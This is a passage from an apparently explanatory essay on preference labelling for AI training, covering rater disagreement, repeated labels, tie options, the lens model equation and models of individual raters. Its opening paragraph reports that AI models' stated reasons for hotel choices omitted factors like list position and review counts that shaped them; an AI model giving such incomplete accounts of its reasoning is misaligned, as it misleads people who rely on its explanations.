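The models' reasons rarely included the number of reviews a hotel had, although this accounted for 9.4% of the total influence on their choices. A hotel's place in the list accounted for 4.1% but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. Belonging to a hotel chain accounted for only 2.0% but appeared in 55% of one model's reasons. Like the shoppers in the stockings experiment, the models left out the effect of position, which would not sound like a good reason. That can't explain every omission, though, because the number of reviews does sound like a good reason. Asking for the reason before the choice changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 percentage points, so it had little effect on the choices, including how much they depended on list order.

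These figures are averages over thousands of choices, but AI raters also allow a direct test of a single reason. If a model says it picked a hotel for its eco-certification, the researcher can remove the certification and run the same choice again. Eight of the eleven models that Baig and colleagues retested made the same choice every time when nothing had changed, so if one of those models chose differently, the edit would almost certainly be the cause. An unchanged choice would be harder to interpret, because the hotel's price might have been enough for the model to pick it anyway. The test is much less useful for human raters, because they would remember their first choice. It is also harder to run on AI answers than on hotels. Reversing the order of two answers is easy, but shortening one without changing anything else a rater might care about is difficult.

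## What can preference labels show about disagreement without reasons?

Preference labels can show whether disagreement is stable if developers ask some raters about the same pair of answers twice. A tie option can show how many raters have no preference. A dataset shows neither if each rater sees a pair only once and has to choose one answer.

### Why an even split is ambiguous

Suppose 100 raters each compare answers A and B once, and 50 choose each. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three explanations that fit this split equally well. The raters may all be alike, each as likely to choose A as B on any occasion. They may form two camps, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. Or they may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice.

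In every case, the next rater's label is a fair coin toss, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based only on these labels can tell any two cases apart more reliably than guessing.

Their theorem also covers uneven splits. It scores a response as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference, and describes each pair of answers with three quantities:

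- μ is the average score across raters.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance between raters in the average score each would give if asked many times.
- α is the share of responses that express no preference.

If raters with no preference choose at random, the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, so the labels reveal μ. But τ and α can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

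When 70% of raters choose A, μ is 0.4. Persistent disagreement could be 0, if every rater has the same 70% chance of choosing A, or as high as 0.84, if 70% of raters always choose A and the other 30% always choose B.

The theorem treats each pair of answers separately and assumes that labels are anonymous. A developer who knows which labels came from the same rater can also look for patterns across pairs. Chen and colleagues did this to estimate stable differences in how much people reward length. Their method requires assuming that length works similarly from one pair to the next, which isn't necessary when a question is repeated.

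### Asking the same rater twice

Let p be a rater's chance of choosing A, and let p̄ be the average of p across raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One rater gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2Var(p) across raters. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves 2Var(p). Scores run from −1 to +1 and p only from 0 to 1, so τ is four times Var(p), which gives

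disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

When 70% of labels favour A, two raters disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If raters contradict their own earlier answers 30% of the time, the gap between the two rates is 12 points and τ is 0.24, about 29% of the 0.84 it would be if every rater were consistent. If raters contradicted themselves 42% of the time, τ would be zero, because asking someone else would produce no more disagreement than asking the same person again.

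The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more persistent than it is. If raters in this example remembered and repeated a third of their answers, they would contradict themselves only 20% of the time, and the estimate of τ would rise from 0.24 to 0.44.

Waiting longer before the repeat reduces this bias, but it gives people more time to change their minds. The formula counts a real change of mind as inconsistency, so it would understate the disagreement that existed on either day. The repeat should also reverse the order of the answers, because otherwise someone who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent.

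In the 70% case, estimating τ for a single pair to within about 0.1 would require more than 300 raters to answer twice. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 single labels per pair and up to 64 repeats, whereas MultiPref has four raters per pair. A developer could more realistically estimate the average τ over hundreds of pairs, since the formula also holds for average rates of disagreement.

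### What a tie option adds

A τ of 0.24 still fits very different groups of raters. Perhaps 40% of them always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, so nobody prefers B. Or perhaps each rater leans towards A or B but chooses unreliably, with 81% of raters choosing A 82% of the time and the other 19% choosing it 20% of the time. In both cases, 70% of labels favour A and raters contradict themselves 30% of the time.

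A tie option would separate these groups. About 60% of responses would be ties if most raters had no preference, and none would be if everyone leaned one way. But a tie option cannot replace repeated labels from the same raters, because an even split without ties could come from two camps or from identical, noisy raters.

If raters can't mark a tie, even the average preference is uncertain unless raters with no preference choose at random. Suppose 30% of raters prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the other 40% have no preference and choose A because it is longer. A would get 70% of the labels, although the raters with a preference are evenly divided.

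Ties account for much of the disagreement in some recent studies. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two raters disagreed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, two human raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one rater called a tie. If the form had required a winner, and raters who called a tie had picked one at random, the two raters would have chosen opposite sides at least 33% of the time.

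Raters may press a single tie button because the answers are equally good, because they cannot compare them, or because they want to skip a hard question. Saravanan and colleagues show that one combined option reveals only the total number of these responses, so a developer who wants to tell them apart needs separate options. Repeating pairs with those options would also show whether the same people keep abstaining.

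### How consistent are raters?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets seldom include the same person answering the same question twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated their earlier preference 68% of the time. That figure comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. Some of the 32% that changed may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversed.

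That study cannot provide an estimate of τ, because participants judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries and nobody else judged the same pairs. But it suggests that if all 32% were reversals, the average τ on similar pairs could be at most 0.36, since two raters who choose independently disagree no more than half the time on average.

The larger repeat studies concern moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, 52 people answered the same six questions twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics to make repeats harder to recognise.

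People gave their usual answer to the three controversial questions about 86% to 88% of the time. To use this figure in the formula, we have to convert it to the chance that a person gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. For someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time, that chance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The table shows approximate results after allowing for differences between people.

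| Choices for the more popular patient | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 63% | 47% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 72% | 40% | 18% | 0.45 |

On each question, τ is more than half its largest possible value. Single labels on the 53–47 question would look like coin tosses, but most of the variation came from stable disagreement between people. The participants may have been unusually consistent, however, since 30 of the 82 people recruited answered too few questions to be included.

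Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI answers. The kidney questions listed a few characteristics in a table, while raters of AI answers must find the relevant differences in the text. They may therefore notice different things on each reading, which would make them less consistent.

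Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues found that on the controversial questions, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the 53–47 question, for example, they averaged 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. People were also less consistent when the weights estimated from their other choices gave the two patients similar scores, and a choice that close can go either way even if the person's priorities stay the same.

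### Is every answer a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone puts together on the spot, so it depends on what they happen to notice.
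- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, or from confusion or inattention.
- A genuine preference is a real view, which is usually stable but may not be fully settled.

They applied this scheme to their 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same answer inconsistently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

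One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because nobody could plausibly feel so differently about a greeting. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since a reader could see the reply as balanced or as evasive. When a model repeated the prompt and received scores of 47 and 1, they called it an artifact.

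These categories depend on the researchers' own view of what people could reasonably care about. All 25 non-attitudes involved social exchanges such as greetings or factual questions, and none involved contested values. The test therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that such failures are common in judgments about values. The scores may also differ simply because PRISM participants usually rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones.

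The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

However, the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. This suggests many people saw a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and maximising power output, so at least some of the variation may not be a reaction to superficial wording. In four other pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, and only 7.9% of ratings strongly contradicted them.

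### What a consistency filter removes

When Ghafouri and colleagues then excluded the less consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In simulations with five raters per prompt, reported in an appendix, 17 majorities changed when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

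For this filter, the researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, instead of repeating questions. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings within a theme were no more alike than their ratings of randomly chosen prompts.

This measure can penalise raters for making careful distinctions. Suppose one rater gives 20 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details. Both prompts concern privacy, so the difference makes the rater look inconsistent. A rater who gives 80 to every privacy prompt and 20 to every financial one would look very consistent, even if some of the privacy prompts were harmless.

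The filter also favours one side of the disagreement. Raters with below-median ratios judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Excluding the others therefore makes the verdicts stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They did find that demographics, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter probably does not remove a particular demographic group. It could still remove people who share a minority view.

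Filters based on real repeats have a related problem. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people who considered more characteristics were less consistent, so excluding inconsistent people would favour those with simple rules, such as always choosing the patient with more years to gain. The most consistent participants also relied more on their main characteristic in later sessions, which may be because they had settled on what mattered most to them or because they were tired.

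A small number of repeated items is also a poor basis for excluding a rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater. Even with 20, a rater whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 70% would usually score between 50% and 90%, and choosing randomly between two answers would produce 50%. The same repeats are far more useful for estimating persistent disagreement across all raters. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of labelling.

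### What repeats cannot explain

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the data a model learns from, such as a rater's values, expertise or understanding of the prompt. A model trained on choices alone combines the judgments of raters with different contexts, much like an election in which each answer earns points for how often it beats the others.

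Preference labels can favour an answer that most people like slightly better over one that matters much more to a minority. Suppose 70% of raters would gain one point of satisfaction from A over B, while 30% would gain five from B over A. The labels favour A by 70 to 30, although B gives more satisfaction on average. One remedy is to train a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. A wide range indicates that hidden context may matter, but does not identify that context.

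Repeated labels show how much disagreement is stable, but not what causes it. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ may reflect differences in values, rating standards or readings of the task. For example, if a developer asks which answer is more helpful, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could choose the same answer every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no consistency test would reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might end that disagreement, but they would not settle a conflict of values. Raters who agree on what "helpful" means may still disagree every time because they weigh the same qualities differently or see different qualities in the answers, and their labels would look the same in both cases.

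## How can a disagreement between two raters be split into its causes?

Asking raters the same questions again can show how much of a disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. The rest can come from raters weighting criteria differently, perceiving the items differently, or understanding a criterion differently. To separate these causes, an analyst needs more information, such as measured cues, each rater's scores on separate criteria, or raters' own accounts of what a criterion means.

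### An equation for agreement

The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, splits the correlation between two people's judgments into parts. Suppose two raters score the same answers, and an analyst fits a weighted sum of the same cues to each rater's scores:

y_1 = ŷ_1 + e_1 and y_2 = ŷ_2 + e_2

Here ŷ_1 and ŷ_2 are the scores predicted from the cues, and e_1 and e_2 are the residuals, the parts that the cues leave unexplained. Least-squares regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with every cue. Both sets of predictions are weighted sums of those cues, so neither rater's residuals correlate with either set. This leaves only two parts of the covariance between the raters:

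Cov(y_1, y_2) = Cov(ŷ_1, ŷ_2) + Cov(e_1, e_2)

Now rescale each rater's scores to a standard deviation of 1. If R_1 is the correlation between Rater 1's scores and the predictions, then the predictions have a standard deviation of R_1 and the residuals √(1 − R_1²). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so

r = G R_1 R_2 + C √(1 − R_1²) √(1 − R_2²)

- r is the correlation between the two raters' scores.
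- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 if the raters give the cues the same relative weights.
- R_1 and R_2 show how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts each rater. Researchers usually read them as measures of consistency.
- C is the correlation between the residuals. It is positive if both raters respond to something the analyst did not measure, or use a cue in the same nonlinear way.

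If two raters have identical weights, R is 0.8 for both and C is 0, their scores correlate at only 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Harries's doctors had an average R of 0.8 on the migraine task, so this value is not unusually low. If scores are normally distributed, two raters choose different answers on a share of pairs equal to arccos(r)/π, or about 28% here. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, call this false disagreement, because the raters agree in principle but not in practice. Inconsistency can also produce false agreement, when raters with different weights happen to make the same choice.

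The equation can estimate how much disagreement would remain if both raters were consistent. Suppose their scores correlate at 0.5, R is 0.8 for both and C is 0. Then G is 0.5/0.64, or about 0.78. The raters choose different answers in 33% of pairs, and would do so in about 21% if both were perfectly consistent. Roughly a third of their disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency and the rest from different weights.

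G also depends on which answers the raters judge. Suppose one rater weights two cues at 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how often these raters would choose differently if both were perfectly consistent and the cues varied equally.

| Correlation between the cues | G | Pairs with different choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 18% |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 30% |

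Different weights cause little disagreement between two raters when answers that are good on one cue tend to be good on the other. The same raters disagree almost three times as often when the answers force a trade-off between the cues. In a 1975 experiment, Brehmer found that people agreed more when the cues were positively correlated, even though their weights had moved less. A developer therefore can't infer that raters share priorities from high agreement on answers that are good or bad on both cues.

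### How large are the terms in practice?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged the terms over 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, each task had 19 participants, who made 88 judgments each. They included only studies that compared judges with actual outcomes and excluded experiments that compared people with each other, so the second R in their equation measures how predictable the outcome is.

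| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Correlation between judgments and outcomes (r) | 0.55 |
| Match between the judge's weights and the best weights (G) | 0.81 |
| Fit of a weighted sum to the judge (R) | 0.80 |
| Fit of a weighted sum to the outcome (R) | 0.79 |
| Correlation between the residuals (C) | 0.05 |

The figure for judges' R is the most useful one here because it describes individual people. The average G measures how well judges' weights matched reality, so it doesn't indicate how well two raters' weights would match each other.

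Raters of AI answers may be harder to predict than these judges because they have to find the relevant features in the text. In tasks with more than three cues, the average R was 0.83 when researchers gave participants the cue values and 0.75 when participants had to work them out. Across all tasks, C was 0.03 when the values were given and 0.13 when participants worked them out. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher C as a sign that judges used information the researchers had left out.

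When the cues predict ratings poorly, the C term can dominate. The cues that Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, together with the model and screen position, left about three quarters of the variation in ratings unexplained. If the fit is no better for individual raters, R is about 0.5. For two raters with identical weights, the first term would then add only 0.25 to their correlation. The equation multiplies C by 0.75, so a C of 0.33 would add about as much, and with a higher C, most of the raters' agreement would come from outside the measured cues.

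A low R also doesn't prove that a rater is inconsistent. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines R both as the reliability of a person's judgments and as how well a weighted sum fits them. But a rater who consistently follows a nonlinear rule can be reliable and still have a low R. Having the rater judge the same items again can distinguish inconsistency from a nonlinear rule.

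Short rating histories make G too low, because random error in the captured weights makes two raters with the same priorities look different. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected a set of 31 studies for measurement error and similar problems, their estimates of the lens model terms increased. An analyst who skips this correction will attribute some of the raters' inconsistency to different weights.

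### Does disagreement end when weights converge?

Kenneth Hammond proposed in 1965 that people whose motives don't clash can still be in conflict because they solve the same problem differently. He and Berndt Brehmer tested this in a series of experiments. They trained two people separately to rely on different cues, then brought them together to judge new cases without telling them that their training had differed.

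For each case, each participant made a judgment and shared it with the other. If they disagreed, they discussed the case until they reached a joint answer. Each then privately wrote down a revised judgment and, in most experiments, learned the correct answer. This procedure let the researchers distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who had only given way in the discussion.

The participants' weights moved closer together, but their judgments still differed almost as much as before. Dhami and Olsson explain that people gave up their old weights faster than they took up new ones, so they became less consistent. In the equation, these two changes can cancel out. For example, if G rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while R falls from 0.95 to 0.70 for both people, the correlation between their judgments goes from 0.45 to 0.44.

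Inconsistency also explained why people disagreed more when the cues predicted the correct answer poorly. Their weights differed no more than on predictable tasks, but each person applied their own weights less consistently.

In *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, McCarthy (1977) suspected that the correct answers kept participants in disagreement, because people adapted to the task instead of to each other. McCarthy's experiment gave no correct answers, made joint judgments optional, and used people who already held opposing views and so needed no training. After free discussion, they disagreed considerably less, and most of the improvement lasted when they judged further cases in private. They also overestimated how much they agreed. McCarthy warns that the result may not hold for people with more complicated policies, because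 all the participants happened to combine the cues linearly.

Disagreement therefore doesn't have to last once weights converge. Like McCarthy's participants, people who rate AI answers bring their own views and rarely learn a correct answer. But when a developer changes its guidelines, raters have to replace old weights with new ones, as participants did in the earlier experiments. If agreement doesn't improve after such a change, the developer should check G and R separately before deciding that raters have ignored the guidelines.

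### Separating weights from perceptions

The lens model equation can't show whether two raters see an answer in the same way. A rater whose choices depend heavily on length may care a lot about informativeness, or may be quick to see a long answer as informative. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs each rater's own scores for both answers on each attribute, and weights for those attributes.

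For each attribute, let a_1 be how much better Rater 1 thinks answer A is than answer B, and let w_1 be the weight Rater 1 gives to the attribute. Adding up w_1 a_1 over all attributes gives Rater 1's overall preference, which is positive if the rater prefers A. The difference between two raters on one attribute is then

w_1 a_1 − w_2 a_2 = (w_1 − w_2)(a_1 + a_2)/2 + (w_1 + w_2)(a_1 − a_2)/2

The first term on the right is the part of the disagreement due to different weights, evaluated at the raters' average perception. The second is the part due to different perceptions, evaluated at their average weight. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two sides are always equal.

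Suppose both raters find answer A more informative and answer B more concise, but differ in the details:

| | Informativeness | Concision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Rater 2's weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Rater 1's perceived difference | 2 | −3 | |
| Rater 2's perceived difference | 1 | −3 | |
| Gap due to weights | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Gap due to perceptions | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

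Rater 1's overall preference is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so Rater 1 chooses A. Rater 2's is 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, so Rater 2 chooses B. Differences in weights account for 1.35 (71%) of the 1.9 gap, and differences in perceptions account for the other 0.55.

The formula uses averages to avoid arbitrarily choosing one rater as the baseline. If we compared the weights using only Rater 1's perceptions, we would attribute 1.5 of the disagreement to weights; using only Rater 2's, we would attribute 1.2. The formula gives the midpoint, 1.35.

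Differences in weights account for 71% of the gap between the two preferences, but removing the larger cause won't necessarily end the disagreement. If Rater 2 adopted Rater 1's weights but kept the same perceptions, Rater 2's preference would rise to −0.2, and the two would still choose different answers. If Rater 1 instead came to see the answers as Rater 2 does, Rater 1's preference would fall to −0.2 and both would choose B. Perceptions account for only 29% of the gap, but changing Rater 1's is enough because Rater 1's preference was closer to zero.

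### What goes wrong with stated weights

Now suppose the analyst has no captured weights and asks the raters instead. Both say that informativeness and concision matter equally, so each has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The part of the gap due to weights is then zero by definition. Perceptions account for 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the remaining 1.4 is unexplained.

These stated weights also predict the wrong choice for Rater 1. They give preferences of −0.5 and −1, which predict that both raters would choose B. The analyst would probably conclude that Rater 1 made a mistake or responded to an attribute missing from the list, when the real cause was a difference in priorities that neither rater reported. This kind of error is a realistic risk, because the stated weights of Harries's doctors were more alike than their captured weights on two of the three tasks.

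An analyst should report the unexplained part separately, as a warning, instead of counting it as a difference in perception or calling it noise. If it shrinks when captured weights replace stated ones in new judgments, the raters probably misjudged their own weights. If it doesn't, the list of attributes may be incomplete, or the raters may not be combining attributes by adding them.

Raters' scores for the attributes can mislead too. If raters choose an answer first and then fill in the scores to match, as MultiPref's raters may have done, the formula will treat the scores as a cause of the choice when they are a result of it.

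The two raters must also use the scale in similar ways. A rater who uses only the middle of a five-point scale will report smaller differences between answers than one who uses all of it, and the formula will count this as a difference in perception. Generally harsh or generous scoring is less of a problem, because a constant shift cancels out when the analyst subtracts one answer's score from the other's.

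### When one word means two things

The calculation so far assumes that both raters mean the same thing by "informative". If they don't, it counts their different definitions in the perception term, even if both see the same things in the text.

The same formula can separate differences in meaning from differences in perception if raters also score narrower features. Suppose each rater's idea of informativeness combines detail and practical advice, and both raters think answer A is 2.5 points more detailed than B and equally practical. If detail makes up 80% of what Rater 1 means by "informative" but only 40% of what Rater 2 means, Rater 1 will see A as 2 points more informative than B and Rater 2 will see it as 1 point more informative, as in the example. All of the 0.55 that seemed to come from different perceptions is then due to different meanings of "informative".

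When two raters agree on an answer's specific features but disagree on the criterion those features are supposed to define, they probably mean different things by the criterion. The features need to be concrete enough to check, such as whether the answer includes an example, or the raters may also disagree about what the features mean.

Correlations between a rater's scores on different criteria are another clue. If one rater's scores for warmth and helpfulness rise and fall together while another's are unrelated, "helpful" may include emotional support for the first rater only. But the first rater might also give high scores on everything to answers they like, so this pattern is only a reason to ask the raters what they mean by "helpful".

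*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined such patterns with interviews. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session in which they reviewed the scales and discussed practice ratings. Each then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

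Agreement was poor on every criterion. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. It was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which was meant to measure how clear a response was about an AI model's limitations.

Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A scored 4. The interviews offered an explanation. Expert C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

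The scores show that Expert C was stricter, but only the interview explains what Expert C was looking for. An analyst could easily check this explanation by searching the 360 responses for such reminders and seeing whether the higher-scoring ones contain them.

Jafari and colleagues see the two psychiatrists' disagreement over "boundaries" as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, but some of it may come from the psychiatrists using the word differently. They would probably agree on whether a response mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. If they scored these two points separately, their disagreement over the word might disappear. They could still disagree about how much a missing reminder should count against a response, which would be a difference in weights.

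The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores also varied widely, at 0.90 for Expert B, 0.40 for Expert A and 0.05 for Expert C. Expert B seems to have treated the two as nearly the same quality, or scored both from a general impression. Expert C's correlation is not very informative, because it depends almost entirely on the 28 responses that Expert C scored something other than 2 for boundaries.

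The study's evidence for "structured disagreement worse than chance" is weaker than it sounds. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers say that when one rater scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can be negative just because some raters are stricter than others. If three raters each gave every response the same score, but each a different one, alpha would be about −0.5. The reliability of 0.087 is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

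Strictness matters when a reward model learns from scores, but it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. If a developer turned Expert C's boundary scores into comparisons, about 85% of randomly chosen pairs would be ties, with both answers scored 2, and most of the gap between the experts would disappear. Expert C's ratings would then add very little information about boundaries, even though Expert C had the most demanding view of them.

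The interviews also revealed broader differences in what the experts considered first. Expert A asked whether a response could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. These look like different weights, but the experts described them after finishing their ratings, and the researchers did not compare them with weights inferred from overall judgments. The experts also didn't rate any response twice, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of the remaining disagreement came from inconsistency, although Expert C was clearly consistent in giving 2s.

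### Finding unclear criteria in advance

Developers can look for this kind of trouble before they collect preference data. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose a test that distinguishes unstable criteria, whose boundaries raters can't apply consistently, from overlapping ones, which apply to the same text at the same time. They tried it on the task of sorting sentences in sales documents by the kind of benefit each sentence offers a buyer.

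Experts had defined three categories of benefit, each with three yes/no criteria. Performance included financial gain, user experience included perceived quality, and safety included mandatory requirements. Five AI models from different families applied all nine criteria to 4,699 sentences, mostly in French. For each criterion, the researchers analyzed only the sentences that at least one model had marked "yes", because agreement that a rare criterion is absent would make that criterion look clearer than it is.

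| Criterion | Unanimous yes | Split 3–2 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 44.9% | 23.3% |
| User well-being | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Brand reputation | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Mandatory requirement | 20.1% | 38.2% |

If the models had answered by tossing coins, about 65% of these sentences would have split 3–2, so even the worst criterion was far from random. Rair and colleagues suggest that perceived quality did better because documents signal it with words such as "premium". "Mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or for the product to work, and the instructions didn't say which. Raters could therefore disagree about what the criterion means, but close votes alone can't show whether they did or whether they read the sentence itself differently.

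Overlap was common too. Of the 1,951 sentences that met at least one criterion, 44.6% fell into two or more categories, although the task allowed only one. For example, a sentence describing a product as faster and intuitive fits both performance and better user experience. Two raters can agree on both points and still choose different categories because nobody has told them which should take priority. The same problem arises in preference data when raters agree that one answer is more accurate and the other clearer, but must choose a single winner.

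The 44.6% is based on a lenient threshold, which counted a sentence in a category if at least one model assigned it there. Some of the overlap may therefore be disagreement between models about which category applies. The researchers report that the main patterns held under stricter thresholds.

To check the results against human judgment, five procurement experts each assigned a single category to 389 sentences and to 111 repeats. They confused performance with user experience most often, using both labels for 37.5% of the sentences that met at least one criterion. The figures for the other two pairs were 16.5% and 14.9%. The models' answers also overlapped most for performance and user experience, at 83.8%, compared with 44.4% and 50.7% for the other pairs. This match is encouraging, but there were only three pairs to compare, and the models ranked the other two in the opposite order from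 the experts.

The experts didn't answer the nine yes/no questions, so the check supports the findings about overlap more than those about unstable criteria. AI models may also share habits from similar training, and could agree on a reading of "mandatory" that people would disagree about. A developer could use a panel of models to find suspect criteria cheaply, then ask a few human raters to apply those criteria to the same answers and explain how they interpreted each criterion.

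## Do models of individual raters predict better when given their reasons?

A model of an individual rater often predicts that rater's judgments better than a pooled model does, but most of the gain comes from the rater's earlier judgments. Raters' own written reasons and self-descriptions have made little measurable difference so far. The evidence is limited because few studies have tested them. More often, studies use descriptions that an AI model inferred from the rater's labels.

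### Four kinds of rater model

Many rater models learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each rater. The model also turns the answer into a vector and predicts the judgment from both, so raters who judge alike end up with similar vectors. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, explains that this design can handle thousands of raters with few labels each. The design scales better than the older approach of giving every rater a separate output layer. However, the numbers in a rater's vector don't have labelled meanings, so a developer can't tell from them why the rater prefers an answer.

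Clusters need less data from each rater, because everyone in a group shares one model. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how well each pair of raters agreed on the texts both had labelled, then grouped the raters who agreed most. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, they sorted 11 raters into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report that models built on these groups did better than majority voting or separate models of each rater. But they scored every model against the majority's label, so the result doesn't show that clusters predict individual raters' labels. The method also requires raters to label some of the same items, which PRISM participants almost never did.

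A developer can instead give each rater a weight for each named attribute, as in policy capturing. These weights are easy to read, but the model misses any attribute that was not named.

Finally, a text profile describes the rater in words, such as "prefers short answers and dislikes lists". A language model reads the profile along with the answers and predicts which answer the rater will choose. Raters can write their own profiles, or an AI model can infer them from the raters' labels.

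### Stated weights as a starting point

Stated weights fit most naturally into a model with named attributes, where they can serve as a first guess about each rater:

w_i = m + B s_i + e_i

Here w_i is the list of rater i's true weights, m is the average across raters, and s_i is the list of rater i's stated weights, measured relative to other raters'. B converts stated weights into expected differences from the average true weights, and the analyst estimates it from all raters together. For example, B could lower the expected weight on length for raters who say they value concision. e_i is the part of rater i's personal difference that the stated weights don't capture.

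The analyst then combines this guess with the weight captured from the rater's own choices. For a single attribute, the best estimate is

λ × captured weight + (1 − λ) × (m + B s_i), where λ = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of e_i across raters, and SE is the standard error of the captured weight. With few choices, SE is large and λ is close to 0, so the estimate stays near the first guess, an effect called shrinkage. As choices accumulate, λ approaches 1 and the influence of the stated weights approaches zero.

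The length weights that Chen and colleagues estimated in PRISM show how much this could help. They averaged 0.23, with a stable spread of 0.17 between people, and six conversations measured them with a reliability of about 0.08. Suppose stated preferences about length correlated at 0.5 with the true weights, and one rater's stated preference implied a weight of 0.10. If the weight captured from that rater's choices were −0.10, the estimates would be:

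| | After 6 conversations | After 60 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stated preference | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| With the stated preference | 0.09 | 0.02 |

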